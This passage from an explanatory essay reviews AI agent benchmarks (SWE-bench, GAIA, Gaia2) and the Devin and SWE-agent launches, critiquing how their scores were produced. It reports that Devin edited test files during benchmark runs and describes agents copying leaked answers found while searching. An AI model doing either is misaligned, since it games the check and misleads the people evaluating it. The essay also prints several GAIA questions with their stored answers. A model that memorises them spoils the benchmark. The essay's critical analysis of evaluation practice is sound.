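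However, the comparison was too small to settle the matter. The benchmark has 244 tasks from 2023, of which Claude 2 resolved about ten. The gap between its scores on old and new tasks is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 by the formula given earlier. The data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage on new tasks to a 3.3-point advantage on old ones. Since Claude 2 scored below 5% overall, memory could have accounted, undetected, for more than half of its successes on old tasks. The result also applies only to the models of 2023. Later evidence of contamination in stronger models contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified.

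Jimenez and colleagues suggested a better safeguard, which is to use their pipeline to produce new tasks from pull requests made after a model's training, so that the model can't have memorised the fixes. This only works if someone keeps producing new tasks and everyone switches to them, but comparing this year's agents with last year's requires the old tasks.

### What a resolved task means

To resolve a task, a system must find the code responsible for a described fault and change it so that a given set of tests passes. This is part of a programmer's job, and it is harder than writing the short functions in HumanEval. Among the issue labels that identify a type, bug labels outnumber feature labels 442 to 167.

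The tests don't measure how good the code is. Jimenez and colleagues warn that passing tests is not enough to guarantee reliable performance, because model-written code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. Two of their examples are patches that passed. In the first, scikit-learn crashed when a user gave one of its statistical methods true/false data. Claude 2 wrote a new function to convert the data to numbers, although the method already called a checking function that could do this with one more argument. In the second, the Requests library gave a misleading error message when a user mistyped a proxy address. Claude 2's patch was shorter than the gold patch (6 lines against 11), but it put the check inside an already complicated and widely used part of the library. The human developers put theirs in a simpler function and created a new error type with a clear name.

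A maintainer might well have asked for changes to both patches. SWE-bench leaves out that review. It also leaves out the discussion of whether a project wants a change at all, because every task comes from a pull request that maintainers accepted. A model also can't ask the person who reported the issue what they meant, so it has to work from vague reports that a developer would clear up with one question.

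A patch can also pass SWE-bench without passing all of a project's tests, because the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 7.8% of patches count as correct but fail the developers' own test suite.

Finally, the tasks are all in Python, so a good score is weak evidence of ability in Java or C, where compilers, build tools and testing habits differ. SWE-bench has since gained a multilingual set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages and a multimodal set of 480 issues that include images. About a third of the Matplotlib issues in the original set also contain images, but the models of 2023 received only text.

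### SWE-bench Lite

Running all 2,294 tasks took a lot of time and money, and most systems solved very few of them. On 19 March 2024, Jimenez, Yang and Geng (2024) released *SWE-bench Lite*, a set of 300 tasks for teams that found the full benchmark too expensive or too discouraging. Even Lite originally took the team behind the coding agent OpenHands several days per run, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself.

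Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose issue text had fewer than 40 words or relied on images, outside links or references to other issues. They also removed tasks whose gold patch edited more than one file, created or deleted a file, or made changes in more than three places. Finally, they removed tasks whose tests check the wording of an error message, because that wording may be impossible to guess. The original filter had caught tests that require an unguessable function name, but not these. They then drew 300 tasks at random from the remaining tasks, which came from 11 of the 12 repositories.

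Lite appears to be easier than the full SWE-bench, although SWE-bench's website now describes it as preserving the original's "difficulty spectrum". Its selection criteria exclude all repairs that span several files, and every model that Jimenez and colleagues ran scored higher on it. Claude 2 scored 1.97% on the full set and 3.00% on Lite, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% and 2.67%. Agents showed a gap too. In August 2024, the best score was 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Different agents may have entered the two rankings, so the tasks need not explain all of that difference, but Lite scores are still not comparable with full ones.

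A smaller set also separates systems less well. On the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus solved 87 tasks and Claude 2 solved 45, a gap of nearly four standard errors. On Lite, they solved 13 and 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

### How the software environment changes a score

A test can fail because the patch is wrong or because the computer has the wrong version of some library, and both count the same in the score. Old code is particularly prone to version problems. Some Django tasks date from 2015 and need Python 3.5 and libraries from the same period.

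The first harness handled this by installing the right Python version and libraries for each release of each project on the user's machine. Jimenez and colleagues had confirmed on their own machines that the gold patch passed for every task, but months later the same installation could produce a different result on someone else's. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, lists complaints from early 2024 that old versions of Python would not install and that some regression tests failed on the unmodified program. With those tests failing, even a perfect patch would count as a failure. In late April another user reported on SWE-bench's issue page that an environment disappeared during installation.

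Meanwhile, the developers had found faults themselves. SWE-bench's *Changelog* (2024) marks several versions of the downloadable package from 31 March with "Do NOT use", because some evaluation settings needed to be validated again. It calls a release from the same day the first working version and strongly advises against using anything older, although the package had been available since November. Over the following week, the developers corrected the code that reads test results for several projects, including seaborn, pylint and Requests. On 15 April they announced major improvements to the harness, including explicit version numbers for the packages it installs.

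The harness counts a test as failed if it can't find the test's result, so a fault in reading results can lower a model's score. Seaborn, pylint and Requests together supply 123 tasks, and Claude 2 resolved eight of them when given the right files. If the harness had lost all the results for these tasks, Claude 2's score would have fallen from 4.8% to about 4.4% with no change in the model or its patches. An agent that was especially good at Requests would have lost more.

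One can check a harness by running the gold patches through it, since they should all pass. OpenDevin, an open-source project to reproduce the commercial agent Devin, did this with its own adapted version of the SWE-bench harness on 79 tasks that Devin's makers had counted as resolved. All 79 gold patches passed, but only 76 of Devin's patches did. The other three did not apply to the code, even though OpenDevin had added a second method of applying patches for when the first failed. The same three patches had passed in the evaluation by Devin's makers, so the difference came from the harness.

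On 27 June 2024 the developers, with support from OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved the harness to Docker, which runs programs in containers. These are isolated environments with their own system files, libraries and settings. The harness builds each container from an image, a stored snapshot of everything the task needs, so the evaluation now depends little on what the user has installed.

Moving to Docker solved many of the harness's problems, but not all of them. The harness came with instructions for building the images, not the images themselves, and Epoch AI points out that these instructions generally do not specify exact library versions. Two people who build the same image a year apart can therefore end up with different software. After the move, a user complained that the harness reported all Sphinx tests as failing, and Ecosyste.ms lists a change that sets exact package versions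 for the Sphinx images. Sphinx supplies 187 tasks, or 8% of the benchmark. Epoch AI later published ready-made public images, but could not build 4 of the 2,294.

Developers often leave out tasks that won't run. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it drops 16 of the 500 tasks in that subset because they do not run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs internet access. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Suppose an agent resolves 75% of 477 tasks, or about 358. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 76.2%, if it resolved them all. That range is wider than many of the leads companies announce. Anthropic repaired the faulty tasks for its later models and went back to using all 500.

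## GAIA: everyday research questions with one checkable answer

SWE-bench grades agents with unit tests that software developers had already written. Everyday research questions, such as how many patients took part in a clinical trial, don't come with such tests, so Mialon and colleagues from Meta, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the Auto-GPT project had people write questions and record the answers. They released GAIA in November 2023 with 466 questions, each of which has one correct answer: a number, a few words or a short list.

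The questions are simple in concept but tedious to work through. Mialon and colleagues compare them to "proof of work", a scheme in which a computer must do a lot of work to produce a result that anyone can check immediately. Most of the difficulty comes from having to get many steps right. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its own mistakes. It will answer a five-step question correctly 77% of the time (0.95^5), a ten-step question 60% of the time and a twenty-step question 36% of the time. Real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain how people with a web browser could easily beat models that did well on law exams.

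### Three questions

One of the easier questions asks for the actual enrollment count of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* (a stomach bacterium) in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The person who wrote it recorded these steps:

1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Click the top link, to nih.gov.
3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
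4. Click "More" and choose "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the trial ran from January to May 2018.
7. Open the "Tabular View".
8. Scroll down to "Actual Enrollment" and copy the number, which is 90.

This took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. An agent may take any other route, as long as it ends with 90.

A harder question comes with a photo of a pint of ice cream. The task is to work out how far the ice cream's butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The agent has to get the fat content from the photo, find the standard in the right version of the article and subtract. The answer is +4.6.

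One of the hardest questions begins with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one appearing much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller one and find out which NASA astronaut group he belonged to. Then it must look up how long each member of that group had spent in space as of August 2023, leave out those who never flew, and give the surname and the minutes for the member with the shortest total. The answer is "White; 5876", a little over four days. A mistake about the photo, the group or any member's flights could make the answer wrong, and GAIA gives no partial credit.

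In the first version of the paper, this question also asked for commas in the number of minutes, although GAIA's general instructions rule them out and the stored answer has none. The later conference version omits the request.

### How people wrote and checked the questions

Mialon and colleagues wrote a first set of questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI. The annotators had to base each question on an attached file or on a reliable source that was unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia. The answer had to be short and unambiguous, stay the same over time and not appear in plain text on the internet. The annotators also had to believe that an assistant able to answer the question would be very useful to them. Mialon and colleagues later added a check that the source website did not disallow bots.

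Two other annotators then independently answered each of 623 draft questions. Both matched the writer's answer for 55% of the drafts, one did for 27%, and neither did for 18%. Mialon and colleagues accepted 68% of the drafts as written, because either everyone agreed or the one person who disagreed had made a mistake, and repaired or discarded the rest. Only 47% of the drafts at Level 3, the hardest level, were fine as written.

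About a third of the draft questions had a fault, even though the writers knew ambiguity was the main danger. Writing, checking and repairing took about two hours per question, or over 900 hours for the full set. The SWE-bench team, by contrast, left nearly all of its task selection to programs.

### Levels, grader and withheld answers

GAIA sorts its questions by the number of steps and tools that the annotators needed:

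| Level | Rough definition | Questions | Answers public | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one tool and five steps | 146 | 53 | 93 |
| 2 | Several tools, about five to ten steps | 245 | 86 | 159 |
| 3 | Any number of tools and steps | 75 | 26 | 49 |
| Total | | 466 | 165 | 301 |

The paper gives the split as 166 and 300, but developers who use the files count 165 and 301. The level definitions are loose; the clinical-trial question, for example, is at Level 1 despite its eight steps. According to the annotators, 355 of the 466 questions need web browsing, 154 need code or a calculator, 138 need images, sound or video, and 129 need the agent to read a particular type of file, such as a spreadsheet.

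Each question follows an instruction to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and a short reply in a set format. The grader compares this reply with the stored answer after minor formatting cleanup that depends on the type of answer. For example, it accepted GPT-4's reply of "$89706.00" for a fast-food chain's total sales, where the stored answer was "89706.00". Grading costs almost nothing, and the same reply always gets the same verdict.

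The tidying can be too generous or too strict. In the discussion thread *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, the user amedhat noted that the grader could accept a differently written version of a sentence about a seagull. In *GAIA-Verified*, the Hugging Face user anivenu (2026) found two stored answers that include an article such as "the", although the assistant is instructed to leave articles out. The grader does not remove them, so an agent that follows the instructions fails both questions.

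Anyone who accepts GAIA's terms can download all the questions, but only 165 come with answers. Developers use these, the validation set, to work on their agents. For the other 301, the test set, they submit their agents' answers to a leaderboard on Hugging Face, which returns a score.

### The scores of 2023

Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without tools, and Auto-GPT, the program behind many of that spring's demonstrations. They also typed the questions into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results contained the answer. The overall scores below weight each level by its number of questions:

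| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7% | 0.24 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% | 0.19 |
| Search engine | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7.4 |

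Auto-GPT did worse than plain GPT-4 at Level 2, where it solved one question out of 245. Mialon and colleagues write that it disappointed at Level 1 too, but in their own figures it scored higher than GPT-4 there. The table of scores in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) shows that, on the withheld questions alone, Auto-GPT answered 15 of 301 correctly and GPT-4 answered 12, a difference well within chance. Auto-GPT's loop and tools therefore gave GPT-4 hardly any advantage. They were also slow. Auto-GPT took longer than a person to answer a Level 1 question, and six out of seven of its answers at that level were wrong.

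Even without tools, GPT-4 could answer some questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the facts they looked up. It could not answer others. When asked which city certain Vietnamese specimens had ended up in, according to a 2010 paper, it replied that it could not browse the internet. A version with web search found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in one query. The city was in the title of the first document it read, so at least this answer was easy to find in plain text, although the annotators had been instructed to avoid that.

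The two headline figures, 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins, both need some care.

Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT search the web, read links or do calculations. At the time, users had to choose them by hand, so Mialon and colleagues picked the ones that seemed most useful for each question, which gave the agent human help with part of the task. Plugins also kept changing or disappearing from the store, and OpenAI removed its own browsing tool and later brought it back. One of the paper's examples, in which GPT-4 finds the colours of a parachute in the film *Goldfinger*, no longer worked with the new version. Mialon and colleagues call the 15% an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with stable tools that it chose itself, and warn that others can't easily reproduce it.

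The human figure comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and it covers only questions that passed the check. A question could pass only if at least one of its two checkers matched the stored answer, so people could not score below 50% on any question that counted. The shares above give roughly

(2 × 55 + 13) / (2 × 68) = 90%

where 13 is the percentage of drafts on which one checker was right and the other had made a mistake. This is close to the reported 92%. Over all 623 drafts, the checkers matched the writer's answer only about 69% of the time, (2 × 55 + 27)/200. Much of that shortfall was the fault of the drafts, and it is reasonable to discard a question that sensible people read in different ways. But no fresh group of people ever took the finished test. The checkers all lived in the United States and most had at least a bachelor's degree, so the 92% is not a measurement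 of the average person either.

### What a score measures

A good GAIA score shows that an agent can search the web, read files, calculate, and combine these steps without a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. These abilities are a large part of what people want from a research assistant. The questions vary so much that an agent can't do well by learning one website or one procedure.

The score depends only on the final answer, so an agent that finds the correct answer, 90, in the wrong trial's record gets full credit. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade how an agent reaches its answer because a question can have many good solution methods and they saw no simple way to grade them.

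GAIA also doesn't test actions that change anything, such as sending an email, so an agent with a perfect score might still send one to the wrong person.

GAIA's questions are also more specific than most real requests. A real user might ask whether some ice cream is unusually fatty, without mentioning federal standards or the 2020 version of a Wikipedia article. A useful assistant would choose a sensible source and cite it, or ask what the user meant. GAIA's questions had to include such details so that only one answer would be correct.

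Finally, all the questions are in English and many rely on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues note that about 80% of the world's people don't speak English and that about half of the web is in other languages.

### From 15% to 93%

Scores rose slowly in 2024 and then very quickly. Some landmarks:

| Date | System | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | MMAC-Copilot | 25.9% | Withheld |
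| September 2024 | Trase | 35.6% | Withheld |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Deep Research | 67.4% | Public |
| 2025 | Trase, improved | 66.8% | Withheld |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | 93.4% | Withheld |

The last column matters because the scores come from different sets of questions. OpenAI announced Deep Research, its web research agent, with a score on the 165 public questions. The investment firm Red Cell Partners, in *trase tops hugging face leaderboard again*, stresses that Trase earned its 66.8% on the withheld ones. The number of attempts also matters. Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores, lists Deep Research at 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% with 64. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on a competing agent, defines its main measure as the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts, though most of its results are for a single attempt.

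The scaffold can matter more than the model. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark*, part of a Princeton project that re-runs published agents, gives results for 14 models in two scaffolds on the public questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same reasoning setting, scored 64.2% in one scaffold and 35.8% in the other. Claude Opus 4 had the best result in these runs, 64.8%, which was well below the best scores developers later obtained on the withheld questions with their own scaffolds.

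CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents, answered 281 of the 301 withheld questions correctly: 91 of 93 at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3. Its account, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), describes a team of at most six engineers who trained no model of their own. They combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a scaffold that checks every action several times and has fallbacks when a tool fails. The scaffold can use up to seven methods to fetch a single web page. The project took five months and cost about $30,000, including $7,000 to run the models.

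Mialon and colleagues expected that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research, and they linked the arrival of artificial general intelligence to AI systems answering such questions as robustly as people do. CustomGPT.ai makes no such claim for its agent. Its engineers attribute the result to careful work on the scaffold, although they also used much better models than GPT-4.

The top score is slightly higher than the human score of 92%, but with 301 questions its standard error is about 1.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The leaders are also too close together to rank. Walker's *GAIA (General AI Assistants)* reproduces a leaderboard snapshot from 15 July 2026 in which the top five systems had between 277 and 281 correct answers. GAIA is close to saturated, and a one-point gain now means very little.

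Withholding the answers doesn't rule out every kind of help either. On Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, developers submit a list of answers, and including a record of how the agent reached them is optional. One person working at the annotators' average speed could get through all 301 questions in about 53 hours, and a developer could then submit those answers or use them to tune an agent. Developers can also learn from earlier attempts. Trase improved its results partly by looking for questions that its agents had got wrong on previous tests because of network errors, and preventing those failures. This may well make an agent better in general, but it also fits the agent to these particular questions. There is no evidence that the leaders cheated, but the leaderboard can't rule it out without requiring records.

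### Web pages change and answers leak

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay, either because models would learn the answers in training or because information would disappear from the web. They wrote that "static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested replacing broken questions every year. By 2025, users on Hugging Face were reporting that individual questions in the public set had wrong answers.

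In July 2026 anivenu audited all 165 public questions and found 27 (16.4%) defective. Nine had a wrong stored answer that could be corrected, and the other 18 had to be removed. In many cases the annotator had been right in 2023 but the source had since changed, for instance because a database had recalculated its figures or a website had deleted pages. In many others, a literal reading of the question led to a different answer from the stored one. Outright mistakes by annotators were less common. Anivenu concludes that GAIA was built carefully, but "on a web that has moved". This is one person's audit, though the evidence for every verdict is public.

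If the audit is right, an agent that always gave the correct answer would score only about 84% on the original public set. The most accurate agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's reliability page for GAIA scores 79.2%, so it would have little room to improve.

If the audit's defect rate also held for the 301 withheld questions, about 49 would be defective, yet the leading system missed only 20. Only the people who hold the answers can check why. The withheld set may have proportionally fewer defects, or the leading agents may match many stored answers that the current web no longer supports, for example because they find archived pages or because their developers have learned from repeated submissions what the grader accepts.

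Leaks are a more direct problem for the public set. A user reported on Hugging Face that Bing had indexed the page with GAIA's data and was showing answers in its results. A search for a University of Leicester paper on whether a boy named Hiccup could catch enough fish to feed his dragon showed the GAIA question about the paper and its answer, 0.1777 cubic metres. An agent doing the search that the question calls for could have copied the answer without opening the paper. The GAIA team responded by requiring users to accept terms before seeing the data, and the terms forbid them to repost it where search engines can read it.

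This kind of contamination happens while the agent takes the test, not during training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes cases by how much the agent sees. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that contain a benchmark's name. In more serious cases, a page gives context that narrows the search. In the worst, a page contains both the question and the answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

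Questions can also leak into training data through a company's own records. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes an agent whose developers drew on 30,104 messages from users of their product for training. They searched those messages for text from the benchmarks they were using and found two of GAIA's public questions, which someone had typed in during internal testing that March. They also checked the agent's records for signs that it had looked up answers. Hugging Face has since closed the leaderboard for the public set because it was "no longer informative".

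The live web also makes a score harder to reproduce, because different search results can lead the same agent to different answers. Mialon and colleagues argued that GAIA is robust to randomness in a model's wording because only the final answer counts, but this doesn't remove the variation caused by search results. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) therefore estimates a probability of success for each GAIA question instead of recording one pass or fail.

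### Gaia2: a simulated phone instead of the live web

Meta presented a successor to GAIA in September 2025 in *ARE* (2025), a paper named after the software platform on which the new benchmark runs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in more detail. The agent operates a simulated smartphone instead of answering questions about the web. The phone has twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis, all filled with an invented owner's data. People wrote 800 scenarios. Another 320 are versions of these in which tools fail at random and irrelevant events occur, or in which the agent must work through other agents instead of using the apps itself.

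Gaia2 tests several abilities that GAIA leaves out. The agent has to act, for example by updating the ages of contacts or booking a cab. Some requests are contradictory or ambiguous, and the agent should ask what the user wants. The simulated world also changes while the agent works. In one scenario, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

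Gaia2 grades an agent by comparing every action that changes something on the phone with a list that annotators wrote. The agent has to perform all the required actions, with the right details, in a workable order and on time, but it may read as much as it likes. A language model judges free text, such as the wording of a message, and ordinary code checks fixed details, such as the recipient. This grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model judging the same runs alone agreed on 72%, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

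The best system that Froger and colleagues tested, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, scored 42.1% overall. It scored 79.6% on search but zero on tasks with deadlines, because the simulated clock keeps running while the model computes its response. When they stopped the clock during that time, GPT-5 completed 34.4% of the deadline tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet, a faster model, went from 8.1% to 26.7%.

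Gaia2 replaces the live web, GAIA's most distinctive feature, with a simulated phone, although Mialon, who also co-wrote Gaia2, had criticised closed environments in 2023. Every agent gets the same phone on every run, and agents can make mistakes without emailing real people.

Few developers seem to have adopted Gaia2 so far. In June 2026, the top score on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was still GPT-5's 42.1%. Meta had submitted every entry itself in September 2025, so the leaderboard had no results for models released in 2026.

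## Devin in March 2024: a video and a benchmark score in one launch

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent that takes instructions in a chat and works with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Wu (2024) presented seven examples of Devin's work, with videos, in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. In one, Devin read a blog post and used its technique to make pictures with hidden messages. In another, it built and published a website that runs the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. The last example was a job from Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers.

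Below the examples, Cognition reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the SWE-bench issues it tried, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. One of the seven examples was a SWE-bench task, a bug in how SymPy calculates logarithms, so a visitor could watch Devin succeed at one benchmark task and then read that it failed at about six in seven of those it tried. Cognition kept the demonstrations and added a benchmark score, which the Auto-GPT posts of 2023 had lacked.

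Much of the press coverage was based on the videos. Bloomberg's headline described an AI that could do its makers' jobs for them. In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, Orosz wrote that he thought the campaign was overreaching and pointed to Devin's one-in-seven success rate. He also noted that outsiders could judge Devin only from videos and the accounts of people with early access.

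### What the 13.86% consisted of

Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reported that Devin had attempted a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks, and resolved 79. By the formula given earlier, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The result is therefore compatible with a rate on the full benchmark of anywhere from 11% to 17%, which makes the second decimal place of the score meaningless.

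Cognition also had to adapt the harness, which was built for models that write out a patch. Cognition gave Devin the issue text, a copy of the repository with the necessary software installed, and up to 45 minutes. It deleted the repository's later history and its link to GitHub, so that Devin couldn't get the human fix from either. When Devin stopped, the harness restored the test files to their original state, collected all other changes as a patch and graded it in the usual way. Cognition's staff also read the successful runs to check that Devin had not found a fix elsewhere on the internet.

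Restoring the test files affected the result for three of the 79 successful patches. These failed when OpenDevin graded them again, because Devin had edited tests and its edits clashed with the new ones. One of the three was for a scikit-learn task that Cognition's report presents as a success. Devin copied a faulty line of code suggested in the issue text, ran a test, and corrected the line after the test showed an error.

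OpenDevin also graded the 491 patches that Cognition had counted as failures, and seven passed, bringing the total to 83 of 570, or 14.6%. But even the gold patch failed on OpenDevin's machines for 120 of those 491 tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had seen every gold patch pass on their own machines, so the cause is more likely the installed software than the tasks. Without those 120 tasks, Devin's score is 83 of 450, or 18.4%. The same set of patches can therefore score 13.9%, 14.6% or 18.4%, depending on the harness and on which tasks count.

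Cognition called the 2023 models "assisted" when they were given the right files and "unassisted" when BM25 chose the files. Claude 2 scored highest in both conditions, with 4.80% assisted and 1.96% unassisted. Cognition classed Devin as unassisted because it had to find the files itself, but the company's chart compared it with the earlier models' higher, assisted scores.

That helped the older models in one way, but they had no tools, while Devin could open files, run tests and correct its mistakes for 45 minutes. Cognition conceded that neither condition was strictly comparable. The nine-point gap between Devin and the best assisted model is about six standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. An agent had beaten models without tools, but the chart included no other agents, so it was impossible to tell whether Devin was good for an agent.

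Cognition reported that 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes and suggested that working in steps had helped. Judging that claim would also require knowing how many of its failures took as long. In a separate experiment, Devin received the new tests in advance and passed 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Cognition rightly kept that result separate from the headline score, because the other systems had not seen the tests.

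### The Upwork video

In April Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel named Internet of Bugs, published a video about the Upwork example. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* and ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* report several of his points. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Devin did a different job from the one posted. The client wanted to run some existing image-recognition models and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it" on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post, which doesn't mention instructions, and told it to work out the rest.
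2. Devin fixed its own mistakes. The video shows it debugging a file that isn't in the client's repository. Devin had written that file itself.
3. The job hardly needed any code. The repository's README, the page of instructions that comes with it, explained what to run, and the steps still worked after a one-line change.
4. The work was clumsy. Devin wrote its own routine for reading a file when the standard library has one, and it ran pointless commands, such as asking for the first five lines of a file and then for the last five of those.
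5. Devin was slow. Brown needed 36 minutes for the job, while Devin spent about six hours.
6. The video shows no payment, although Cognition had advertised it as Devin making money on Upwork.

Devin got somebody else's model running and wrote a report on the output, which was more than most agents could do in March 2024. The clumsy code and the six hours might be forgivable in an early product, but the first and last points are harder to excuse because they concern what Cognition told people they were watching. The client, who calls himself Felipe, posted a video about what Devin had got wrong. 80 Level also cites Devansh, an AI researcher, who noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box. Cognition had apparently searched for this type of job, which is normal in advertising but makes Devin's success weaker evidence of how it would do on other jobs.

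After Orosz shared Brown's criticism, Cognition's team responded with clarifications, according to Turing Post. ITPro asked the company for comment in 2025 and had no reply by the time it published. The developer swyx, who had used Devin to get an app into the App Store, had defended it a week before Orosz's post and advised people to ignore anyone who hadn't tried it. He found it slow, expensive and bad at design, but still the best coding agent he had seen. Most people couldn't try Devin themselves because it stayed behind a waiting list until December.

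### SWE-agent, three weeks later

On 2 April the Princeton group that developed SWE-bench released its own agent, SWE-agent, along with the code. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels* gives SWE-agent's score at release as 12.29%. When the SWE-agent paper appeared in May, the score was 12.47%, or 286 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

This is lower than Devin's 13.86%, but by less than one standard error of the difference. *AutoCodeRover* (2024), a paper on another open agent, has a better comparison because it scores both agents on the same 570 tasks, which Cognition had listed publicly. It reports that SWE-agent resolved 77 of them and Devin 79.

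The model inside SWE-agent was GPT-4 Turbo, which anyone could rent and which had scored 1.31% when it wrote patches in one go. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, started from the observation that models struggle with an ordinary Linux command line. Printing a file of 3,000 lines fills the model's input with irrelevant code. Changing several lines takes fiddly commands, and the computer gives no sign of whether the change worked. Human programmers avoid such trouble by using an editor, so the team built something similar for a model:

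- `open` shows 100 lines of a file with line numbers, and states how many lines lie above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a given line.
- `edit 404:407` replaces those four lines with new text and displays the result.
- Before an edit takes effect, a linter (a program that checks code for basic errors) examines it. If the edit would break the file, the software discards it and shows the agent the error, the rejected version and the original.
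- The search commands list at most 50 results. If there are more, the agent has to search for something narrower.
- The software keeps the last five results in full and shortens older ones to a single line each.

The agent typically starts by writing a short script to reproduce the bug or by searching for the code responsible. After that, it mostly edits the code, runs it and edits again.

The linter is there because one bad edit tends to lead to more. The agent eventually made a valid edit 90.5% of the time when it started one, but only 57.2% of the time after a single rejected attempt. One drawback is that an agent removing a variable in two steps has to delete the uses before the definition, because the linter rejects code that refers to an undefined name.

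Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the interface on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, always with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Set-up | Tasks resolved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| No agent: patch written in one go | 8 | 2.7% |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | 33 | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without the linter | 45 | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent that shows whole files | 38 | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent that shows search results one by one | 36 | 12.0% |
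| SWE-agent without the `edit` command | 31 | 10.3% |

With 300 tasks, the smaller gaps, such as the three points for the linter, could be due to chance. SWE-agent's seven-point lead over the command-line agent is more than two standard errors, and the gap between either agent and the model without tools is far larger. Both agents received a worked example of a solved task in that seven-point comparison. The 10.7-point lead in the paper's introduction compares SWE-agent with an example to a command-line agent without one.

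In the table, SWE-agent scored about 1.4 times as high on Lite as on the full benchmark. If the same ratio held for the plain command-line agent, it would score 7% or 8% on the full benchmark. This rough estimate is well above the 4.80% of the best assisted model in Cognition's comparison.

### Whose score is it?

Yang and colleagues also ran SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus. On the full benchmark the two models compare as follows:

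| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Patch written in one go | 1.31% | 3.79% |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 10.46% |

Claude 3 Opus scored almost three times as high as GPT-4 Turbo when each model wrote its fix in one go, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher inside SWE-agent. The team had developed the interface with GPT-4 Turbo, so it may suit that model better. Either way, the ranking depends on the scaffold, so a SWE-bench score measures the model and scaffold together. Attributing the 12.47% to GPT-4 Turbo or SWE-agent alone is misleading.

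Outsiders could not separate the models' contribution to Devin's performance from that of the rest of the system, because Cognition had not named the models. The AI Agent Index's *Devin* entry lists them as variable, with OpenAI's o1 among them. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (September 2024) describes testing a simplified Devin on an internal benchmark, cognition-golden. The company replaced GPT-4o with o1 models in some parts of the system, left the rest unchanged, and saw a significant improvement. The version on sale, which used models further trained on Cognition's own data, scored 74.2%. Because the benchmark is internal, nobody outside the company can compare these scores with those of other agents.

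By June, Aider (2024), a chat-based coding tool, had overtaken Devin by solving 108 of the same 570 tasks, or 18.9%. Its developers describe it as "Interactive, not agentic" and gave the model far less freedom than Devin had. Aider's lead doesn't prove that its scaffold was better, because it used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, after Devin's launch. The harness also made a second attempt with Claude 3 Opus whenever the first patch looked faulty. With GPT-4o and a single attempt, the score was 17.0%.

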